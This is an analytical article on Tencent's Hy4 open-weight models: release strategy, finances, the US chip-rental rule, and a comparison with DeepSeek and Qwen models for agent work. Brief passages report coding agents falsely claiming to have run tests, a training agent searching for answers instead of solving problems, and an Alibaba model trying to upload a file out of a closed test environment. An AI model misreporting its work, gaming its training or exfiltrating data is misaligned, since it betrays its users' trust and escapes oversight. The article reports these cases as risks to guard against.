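Tencent published Hunyuan-Large seven months before Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5, so by that measure Tencent was second. But it then kept its best language models of 2025 closed. If Tencent's bet on open weights only began with Hy3, Baidu was earlier, although Baidu returned to a closed flagship within five months.

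Alibaba has published many strong models, but it has usually kept the largest ones, sold under the name Max, on its own servers. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in the week of 16 November. Given that history, any plan that depends on downloading a Max model is risky until the files appear on Alibaba's official accounts. Tencent has published its flagship, which Alibaba did not do with Qwen3-Max.

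Tencent released Hunyuan-Large under its own licence, which excluded the European Union and required very large services to ask for permission. Hy4 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has neither restriction. For a European company, a return to the old terms would be almost as bad as a closed model.

### What Tencent gains from publishing

The clearest gain is attention from developers. The Reddit session on 21 November drew more than 300 comments, according to *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (董道力, 2026). Many came from people who wanted a smaller model. 字母榜 reports that the Hunyuan team said it was adapting its models to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal machines, and planned a model that fits in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Such work brings in little money directly, but it makes sense if Tencent wants developers to get used to its models and later choose them at work.

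Publishing the weights also brings Tencent some useful feedback. One developer in the session had built a private test from mistakes coding agents had made, such as claiming to have run tests they never ran. Hy4 flash was the first model to pass all of it. However, most of Tencent's feedback comes from users of WorkBuddy and its other hosted products. Tencent could collect that feedback without publishing the weights, so wanting feedback is a better explanation for its early previews than for its open weights.

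Another likely motive is reputation. Publishing weights lets a company that is catching up prove its progress, because outsiders can test the model themselves. After the two November releases, Tencent began to overcome the criticism that it was slow in AI, according to 东方财富网. Its chatbot Yuanbao hadn't achieved this. On the results call on 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said Yuanbao had been less successful than expected and that the company had sharply cut spending on it, 卫夕指北 reports.

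Recruitment is a plausible motive, but it has the least evidence. Researchers often like to work on models that other people can examine, and in the Reddit session the team took questions about how young people can enter the field. But Tencent hasn't said that open weights help it hire, and it was raising its research budget quickly anyway.

Tencent may also publish Hy4's weights to lower the price of the models it buys. WorkBuddy is a big customer of other companies' open-weight models, and publishing Hy4 gives other hosts a free alternative to them, which should push their prices down. Tencent hasn't given this as a motive, but it fits the business better than a wish to sell Hy4 by itself.

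### How a free model can earn money

Together AI can sell access to Hy4 without paying Tencent anything. Tencent can still earn money from Hy4 by selling a product built around it, selling access through its own cloud, and renting out chips. Most customers will find it cheaper to rent the model than to run it themselves, so Tencent's main competitors in selling access are other hosts.

Third-quarter figures show both the growth and the cost. Amounts are in yuan, at roughly 6.7 to the dollar, and come from Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026), DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026) and 卫夕指北's account of the call.

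| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 207.3 billion | Up 8% in a year |
| Cloud revenue | Amount not disclosed | Up 35% in a year, against 21% in the second quarter |
| Research and development | 32.4 billion | Up 42% in a year |
| Capital expenditure | 81.4 billion | Up 527% in a year |
| Cash paid for capital expenditure | 65.1 billion | Up 226% in a year |
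| Operating loss on new AI products | 15.2 billion | 10.5 billion in the second quarter |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 billion | +16.9 billion without prepayments for computing |
| WorkBuddy's daily users | Over 10 million | |

Tencent attributed the cloud growth to WorkBuddy, whose revenue was more than five times that of the previous quarter, and to sales of model access, which more than tripled, and chip rentals, which rose by over 30%. None of these figures measures Hy4's contribution separately. Hy4 came out after the quarter ended and shares Tencent's cloud with other companies' models.

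Lau put WorkBuddy's revenue at more than $500 million a year, extrapolating from the previous seven days. 卫夕指北 points out that those days fell just after Hy4's launch and around the end of a free offer, so the week may have been unusually good. The figure is also gross revenue, some of which Tencent has to pass on to the developers of other models.

$500 million a year is about $50 for each of the ten million daily users. Those users consume about 100 trillion tokens a day, so Tencent takes in roughly 1.4 cents per million tokens, which is less than Hy4's lowest rate of 4.2 cents for cached input. The average is presumably so low because many people use free allowances or cheaper models. A few pay far more, and Lau mentioned users who spend up to 40,000 yuan (about $6,000) a month on tokens.

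The new AI products, which include Hunyuan, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, lost money at an annual rate of about $9 billion. Only a small part of that comes from serving users. By 卫夕指北's arithmetic, the products' effect on gross profit accounts for about 2 billion yuan of the 15.2 billion yuan loss, and research accounts for most of the rest. A much larger WorkBuddy could therefore pay for a lot of research, if Tencent doesn't have to cut WorkBuddy's prices.

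Tencent can afford to wait because its stakes in listed companies are worth 505.4 billion yuan. It did go from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan to net debt of 13.7 billion in three months, mainly because it paid for computing in advance. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, expects the prepayments to fall now that the long-term contracts are in place, but 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that investment in computing will continue until 2028.

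An analyst asked whether the cheap Hy4 flash would lower the average price of tokens in WorkBuddy. Lau replied that flash models attract customers and stronger models earn the money. If so, Tencent would have a commercial reason to publish its small models and withhold the strong ones, including the next flagship, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

However, in a talk at Tsinghua University on 18 November, Yao estimated that a lead in a new ability lasts only three to six months before rivals match it and put pressure on the price, according to 董道力. A company that believes this gives up little by publishing a model that rivals are about to match. It could also protect most of its income by waiting a few months before releasing the weights.

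### What the chip rule changes

The United States already barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies got around this by renting computing power in other countries. On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule intended to stop this, and it took effect on 19 November.

The rule has two main parts, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

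卫夕指北 gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

To see what that allows, take the usual estimate of the arithmetic needed for pre-training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

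Tencent hasn't published how many tokens Hy4 was trained on. If it was 30 trillion, which is a guess, training its 49 billion active parameters took about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It would take 760 H100s about eleven months to do that at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A model with twice the active parameters and twice the training text would take them nearly four years. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad to fine-tune Hy4, but not enough to train a much larger successor on a normal schedule.

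On the results call, Lau described the restrictions as "unfortunate" and said, "It sets everyone back in China." He also said the next Hunyuan model would now take longer to train, Ganglani reports. According to 钛媒体, he said that both rented and self-built computing power were constrained, but that Tencent was getting more out of its computing every year.

Mitchell said, however, that the controls had not affected Tencent's cloud business, because it mainly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Lau was more careful and said domestic supply should be enough, particularly for Tencent's smaller models. He expects the controls to speed up the development of Chinese chips in the long run.

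The rule therefore poses little risk to Hy4's users. It depends on where a data centre's customer is based, not on where the model comes from, so an American host can continue serving Hy4 to American customers. The rule may even give Tencent more reason to publish weights, because hosts abroad can serve foreign users with chips that Tencent would struggle to rent.

Tencent has been short of chips before. In November 2025, Lau said the company had enough chips for its own use, but that its cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). By the third quarter of 2026, Tencent was renting more of its capacity to outside customers. If training chips become scarce again, it will have to choose between serving those customers and training its next model.

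Alibaba seems slightly better placed because it designs its own chips. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the chips can already support the training of very large models, and that production should increase in 2027 or 2028. But he warned that cloud growth could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%. He also said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen.

### Smaller models can win, but the next one will be larger

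In the Reddit session, a developer asked why Hy4 had only about 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Moonshot were moving towards three or even five trillion. The team answered that Hy3 and Hy4 had shown that a well-made smaller model can beat a larger one, that it costs less, and that its developers learn more from it. In another answer, the team said the next generation would be significantly larger.

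These statements are compatible. A carefully trained small model can beat a poorly trained large one, but more parameters still help when training is equally good. Tencent's own results fit this. Hy4 flash, with 224 billion parameters, scored about nine points below Hy4 on WorkIndex. The two models also differ in design and training, so size may not explain the whole gap.

There is a reasonable case that Hy4's size was a deliberate choice. The team had just rebuilt its training systems, and a failed run would have been much more expensive at three trillion parameters. Yao also had reason to test ideas at several sizes before going larger. As a doctoral student, he trained a 13-billion-parameter model to use his ReAct method and got such bad results that he doubted the idea. He later concluded that the model may have been too small.

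Limited access to advanced chips is another possible explanation. Yicai Global reports that when asked whether Hunyuan could reach the frontier under this constraint, the team said it was getting the most out of the resources it had. The same constraint may help explain why the team ran fewer ablations than it wanted before training Hy4. 董道力 concludes that the evidence can't fully separate the two explanations.

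Tencent finished Hy4 before the November rule, so that rule can't explain the model's size, though older restrictions could. Most likely Tencent chose a size that suited the chips it could get. It has said it wants its next model to be larger, and how soon it can build one will depend on its chip supply.

Tencent has released a major version about every two months since April. 卫夕指北 writes that investors had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year and that it will now probably come later. Tencent hasn't given a date or a size for Hy5. It plans to train Hy4 further with reinforcement learning, so an improved Hy4 could well appear before Hy5.

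### Will the next model be open?

At the launch, Tencent spoke of its "commitment to responsible open-source AI development", but it didn't promise to publish future models. In the Reddit session, somebody asked whether Tencent would still release the weights if it one day had the strongest AI in the world. According to 字母榜, the team confirmed only that it would continue its open approach at this stage.

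Tencent is most likely to keep publishing weights for its small models. Hy4-mini is on the team's roadmap, a "Flash Lite" is on the way, and the team is considering a model of 24 to 31 billion parameters in which every parameter is active. People asked for these models so that they could run them on their own machines, which they can't do without the weights.

Tencent will probably publish the next flagship's weights too if the model still trails the best closed ones. Publishing would then earn Tencent attention and trust while giving away little that customers couldn't get elsewhere. Tencent would have less reason to publish if the model took a clear lead, if WorkBuddy's income came to depend on having it exclusively, or if safety tests found dangerous abilities. Baidu's return to a closed flagship and Tencent's own record in 2025 show how quickly such a decision can change.

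Government policy could also decide whether Tencent keeps publishing weights. China's State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, so policy generally favours publishing. But in October the government drafted export controls on AI hacking technology. If the final version treats publication as an export, Tencent might have to filter its next model more heavily or keep it on its own servers.

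The American chip rule restricts hardware and computing power, but it doesn't stop Tencent from publishing weights. American policy can still affect who may use them. In January 2025, the US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies, a label Tencent disputes. A company that sells to the department should check the current rules before it puts Hy4 into a product.

A much longer wait for the weights than Hy4's sixteen days would be an early sign that Tencent's release policy was changing. A wait of several months would suggest that Tencent had begun to sell a period of exclusive access. If Tencent offered its flagship only through its cloud while publishing the weights of small models, it would have adopted Alibaba's approach.

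A company building on Hy4 can easily prepare for either by storing a copy of the weights and of the software version that runs them, and by keeping a set of its own tasks to test possible replacements. Its fine-tuning examples are also worth keeping, because a LoRA trained for Hy4 won't fit another model and the company can use the examples to train a new one.

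## Choosing between Hy4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max Preview for agents

Alibaba has retired Qwen4-Max Preview, so a buyer now has to compare Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the finished Qwen4-Max. Alibaba opened the preview on 11 November 2026 and released the finished model on 16 November. Tencent's smaller Hy4 flash is a fourth option, and it is probably the best of the four for simple work.

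### Size, licence and price

DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September. Despite its name, it is a large model, with 552 billion parameters. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running it, lists another 196 billion in Engram, a table of stored numbers that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens. Engram takes up memory but needs very little arithmetic.

Qwen4-Max is about three times the size of Hy4. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba sells access to the model but does not release its weights. It plans to release the weights of smaller Qwen4 models, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

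| | Hy4 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen4-Max | Hy4 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2026 | 4 November | 10 September | 16 November (preview 11 November) | 16 November |
| Total parameters | 770 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in Engram | 2.4 trillion | About 224 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | Undisclosed | About 12 billion |
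| Context window | About 1 million tokens | About 1 million | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Input | Text, images, video | Text, images | Text, images, video | Text, images |
| Weights published | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Probably MIT (unconfirmed) | None for the weights | Tencent Hy License |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.834 | $0.30 at DeepInfra | $1.50 | About a tenth of Hy4's |
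| Price per million output tokens | $2.501 | $1.20 at DeepInfra | $4.50 | About a tenth of Hy4's |

DeepSeek published an earlier model, V4-Flash-0731, under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. V4.1-Flash probably has the same terms, but a company should read the licence file that comes with the weights. Hy4 has an Apache licence, but TechNode reports that Tencent released Hy4 flash under its own Tencent Hy License. Tencent's 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large excluded the European Union, so European companies in particular should read the Hy4 flash licence before they run the model.

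DeepSeek says in its launch note that it charges half as much off-peak as at peak times, but gives no amounts. The prices in the table come from DeepInfra, an outside host, which charges 1.5 times its standard price for priority service and 0.8 times for its Flex service. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists Qwen4-Max at 10 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output in Beijing, and about 9% more in Singapore.

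### How each company builds for agents

According to 字母榜, Tencent built Hy4 preview's training data around the work of its own staff experts. Tencent also puts its models into its own products early, and had connected Hy3 preview to 131 of them by May, 字母榜 reports. But realistic tasks don't guarantee that a model learns the intended skill. The Hunyuan team gave the example of an agent that has internet access during training and searches for the answer instead of solving the problem. The researchers have to prevent this before they can tell whether the training worked.

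Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, like Tencent's, are available in finished products. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max in its office agent QwenWork and its programming tool Qoder. DeepSeek names Tencent's WorkBuddy as an official partner, so WorkBuddy customers can use DeepSeek's model without leaving Tencent's product. Hy4 differs from the other two in the kind of work in its training data, such as finance, game development and 3D design.

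DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a distinctive design that reduces the computation needed to process long inputs. Its first 20 layers form an encoder and its other 20 form a decoder, which computes its long-range KV cache from the encoder's final output. Input tokens therefore need to pass through only the encoder, while each token the model generates passes through both halves. As a result, the model uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters (1.4%) per input token and 16 billion (2.9%) per output token. Hy4 uses 6.4% of its parameters for both.

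When Hy4 preview built the platform game in 116 steps, the host had to process about 194,000 tokens of new input and 127,000 tokens of output. Multiplying each count by the active parameters, and leaving out attention, gives 4.4 times as much computation for Hy4 as for DeepSeek's model.

The difference in memory is much larger. According to DeepSeek, the part of V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, compared with roughly 95 kilobytes for Hy4 preview. A full context window therefore takes less than one gigabyte with V4.1-Flash and about 100 gigabytes with Hy4 preview. Some of the saving comes from storing the cache in four-bit numbers, which are less precise.

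DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks above Hy4 on the Vals Index, even though it is very sparse and the Hunyuan team sees drawbacks in very sparse models. It also has a reasoning setting from 1 to 100, so an agent can use a low value for renaming files and a high one for debugging. Users of Hy4 preview could only turn reasoning on or off.

DeepSeek's agent software, DSH, is a weaker reason to choose V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek doesn't mention DSH in its launch note for the model. It recommends WorkBuddy and OpenCode, a programming agent, and anyone who uses either one gets that program's tools instead of DSH's.

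Alibaba aimed the Qwen4-Max preview at much the same work as Hy4. 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026) lists programming, 3D modelling, web design, office work and operating software. With the finished model, Alibaba released a plug-in that lets an agent deliver a first version and revise it as the user comments.

Alibaba's subscription terms ruled out many uses of the preview. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of its team subscription, customers may use the subscription only interactively in approved programming and agent tools, not in automated scripts or an application's back end. The preview cost as little as 20% of the standard rate by day and 8% at night. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the personal subscription says requests that still use the preview's name now go to Qwen4-Max at the standard rate. Anyone who hasn't changed the setting could therefore pay five times as much by day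 and 12.5 times as much at night. Alibaba uses personal subscribers' inputs to improve its models, but not team subscribers'.

### Which results can be compared

Neither Hy4 nor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is clearly ahead across the several tests that compare them. Hy4 came first in Tencent's blind finance test, but by a margin that could be due to chance, and Vals AI ranked DeepSeek's model higher. 钛媒体 reports that Hy4 came second among Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index, which would put it above DeepSeek's model, but the article is labelled as AI-generated. Buyers can reasonably treat the two as about equally capable until a trial on their own work shows otherwise.

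None of those comparisons includes Qwen4-Max. In Alibaba's own charts, as Stan reports them, it scored 75.7 on DeepSWE v1.1, a programming test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 74.2. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, well behind Opus with 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 with 67.2. That 48.5 can't safely be compared with the 39% that Hy4 got on Vals AI's terminal tasks, because Alibaba and Vals AI may have used different tasks, time limits and harnesses, any of which could produce a gap of nine points. Qwen4-Max may well be stronger than Hy4, given its size, but these scores aren't enough to show it.

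### Hy4 flash

Hy4 flash differs from Hy4 in design as well as size. About 64 billion of its parameters are in an Engram table like DeepSeek's, according to 钛媒体, and a server can keep that table in ordinary memory instead of on its expensive AI chips. Some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, which cuts the KV cache to a quarter. 钛媒体 also reports that the model runs smoothly on machines with 128 gigabytes of memory or more. That must mean a compressed copy, since the other 156 billion parameters would take 156 gigabytes even at eight bits each.

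Tencent trained Hy4 flash partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's worked solutions. 字母榜 reports that Tencent then used reinforcement learning to shorten the model's reasoning, which halved the output tokens per task. On Tencent's WorkIndex, Hy4 flash scored 42.1 against Hy4's 51.4, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. Its price per token is about a tenth of Hy4's, so it must also have used roughly half as many tokens.

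The best evidence of Hy4 flash's quality is the test in which 85 Tencent employees rated it 2.79 and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.81 on 259 tasks. If the differences between the two models' ratings on single tasks have a standard deviation of one point, as assumed for the other blind tests, the true gap is probably between 0.14 points in Haiku's favour and 0.10 in Hy4 flash's. The two are therefore close for this kind of work, at least as judged by people who already use WorkBuddy.

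The only comparison between Hy4 flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes from the developer in the Reddit session whose private tests Hy4 flash was the first to pass. 钛媒体 reports that Hy4 flash also finished them faster than DeepSeek's model. This is a good reason to include Hy4 flash in a trial, but not enough to choose it without one.

### The cost of a finished task

The lowest price per token doesn't always give the lowest bill. Here is what the platform-game job would cost if every model used exactly as many tokens as Hy4 preview did:

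| | New input | Output | Cached input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | $0.16 | $0.32 | $0.45 | $0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at DeepInfra | $0.06 | $0.15 | $0.64 | $0.85 |
| Qwen4-Max | $0.36 | $0.57 | $1.60 | $2.53 |
| Hy4 flash | | | | About $0.09 |

DeepInfra's prices for input and output are less than half of Tencent's, but the job costs only 8% less there because cached input costs more, apparently $0.06 per million tokens compared with $0.042 at Tencent. If cached input cost $0.02, the job would cost 42 cents, so the first thing to look up is the price of cached input on DeepSeek's own service.

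The figure for Qwen4-Max assumes the model supports explicit caching, for which Alibaba charges 125% of the input price to store text and 10% to reuse it. Without a discount for cached input, the job would cost about $17.

In practice, the models won't use the same number of tokens, and newer models often use fewer. On Work360, Alibaba's internal office test, the average cost of a task fell 58%, from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan ($1.67) with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had cut its Beijing prices by only a sixth, so the new model must have used about half as many tokens. Work360 and WorkIndex contain different tasks, so the $1.67 isn't comparable with Tencent's costs per task.

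Failed attempts cost money too, and so do the people who check the results. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs h, and it succeeds with probability p, then the average cost of a finished task is

(c + h) / p,

provided that somebody repeats failed tasks until one succeeds and each attempt is independent.

This illustration uses Tencent's figure of 78 cents per task for Hy4 and a twentieth of that for Hy4 flash. It also treats the WorkIndex scores as success rates, which they may not be.

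| Cost of checking one attempt | Hy4 flash | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.09 | $1.52 |
| $1 | $2.47 | $3.46 |
| $5 | $11.97 | $11.25 |
| $10 | $23.85 | $20.97 |

The two models cost the same when checking a result costs about $3.30, or five minutes' work by an employee who costs $40 an hour. Hy4 flash is far cheaper when software can check the result, for example by adding up the lines of an invoice. But when an analyst needs half an hour to check each report, Hy4's higher success rate is worth more than the saving on tokens.

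### A bank that must keep its data in-house

The bank can rule out Qwen4-Max because it can't download that model's weights. For agents that read long documents, it should probably choose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Hy4 as the alternative.

The main reason is that one server can run many more agents with DeepSeek's model. The eight-chip MI355X server considered earlier has room for about 1.27 million tokens of Hy4's cache, or about 13 agents. The same memory would hold about 135 million tokens of DeepSeek's long-range cache. With DeepSeek's model, computing capacity would limit the number of agents long before memory did, but the model also needs less computation than Hy4. The two models scored nearly the same in Tencent's finance test, so the bank would give up little or no quality.

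The size of the weights makes little difference when choosing between Hy4 and V4.1-Flash. At one byte per parameter, V4.1-Flash and its Engram table take about 750 gigabytes, and Hy4's eight-bit version takes roughly 800, so either model would fit on the same server.

Three things could change the recommendation. The bank's lawyers might not accept V4.1-Flash's licence, in which case Hy4 would be the choice because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. Hy4 might do clearly better on the bank's own reports, since Tencent trained it on fund research and securities analysis. Or the agents might have to work in desktop programs, which Tencent specifically trained Hy4 to use.

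Running downloaded weights on the bank's own server isn't enough to keep its data from leaving. In October, the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment, as Stan reports. Any agent with a command line can attempt this, whichever company trained it, and a misleading document could prompt the attempt. The bank should block all outgoing connections from the agent's server except those to the few internal systems it needs, and log the attempts.

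### A small team with many simple tasks

A team of five that processes 2,000 forms, tables and short summaries a day should use Hy4 flash through Tencent's API. The Hunyuan team recommends Hy4 flash for everyday documents and slides, and the larger Hy4 for complex programming with many steps.

In the test with Tencent's employees, Hy4 flash cost 0.26 yuan per task, or about 4 cents, so 2,000 tasks a day would cost about $78. Running them on Hy4, at 20 times the cost, would come to about $1,550 a day. Simple forms may cost less than 4 cents each, because the employees' tasks included more demanding office work.

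The median task took 6.7 minutes from start to delivery. If the average is close to that, 2,000 tasks take about 223 hours of agent time a day, so the team needs around 28 agents running at once during an eight-hour day, or nine or ten around the clock. Before building anything, the team should ask Tencent whether its account allows that many agents at once.

The team can still use Hy4 for the hard cases. If software checks every result and sends the failed 20% to Hy4, the average task costs 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 times as much as with Hy4 flash alone, but a quarter as much as using Hy4 for everything. This works only if the software can recognise a bad summary. Otherwise, the team will send it out as if it were good.

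DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is worth testing for work that can wait, because DeepSeek charges half price off-peak. Alibaba's cheap subscriptions forbid automated scripts, so the team would have to pay the full API price for Qwen4-Max.

### An agent that must operate desktop software

A developer whose agent has to click through desktop programs should start with a closed model such as Claude Fable 5, if the agent is allowed to send screenshots outside the organization. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks on the OSWorld-Verified test. Tencent's launch announcement gives no Hy4 score for that test.

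If the screenshots have to stay in-house, Hy4 is the model to try, because Tencent trained it to operate a computer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can read a screenshot, but DeepSeek's launch note doesn't mention computer use, which takes more than recognising buttons. Qwen4-Max is a reasonable second hosted model to test, because Alibaba lists operating software among its intended uses.

The developer can compare two models on 50 typical tasks, resetting a virtual machine to the same state before each attempt. Fifty tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, but not a gap of five points. Counting damaging failures, such as overwriting a drawing, separately from harmless ones also helps. A model that completes 80% of tasks and stops when it gets stuck may be more useful than one that completes 85% and occasionally deletes a file.

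### When a closed model is the better choice

The best closed models are well ahead of Hy4 on difficult work, scoring 65 to its 35 on the Intelligence Index in November. They are worth their higher price when failures are expensive. In an invented example, a closed model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while an open one costs $1 and succeeds 50% of the time. By the formula above, the closed model is cheaper per finished task when checking an attempt costs more than about $5.70, or eight or nine minutes of the same employee's time. Checking a long programming job or a legal analysis usually takes longer than that.

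A small company with ordinary data and no one to maintain a server also has little reason to insist on published weights. It can use whichever hosted model does best on its own tasks and switch when a better one appears.

The main drawback of a closed model is that its owner can withdraw it. Any hosting provider can also stop serving a model whose weights are public. On 14 September, DeepSeek began redirecting all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, at the new model's prices, until a V4.1-Pro is ready. DeepSeek says tests by several parties put the new model ahead, so most customers probably gained. But someone who had spent weeks checking V4-Pro's behaviour for a regulated process had to start again, or find the old weights and run them. A company that needs a model to behave the same way for years should choose one it can download.
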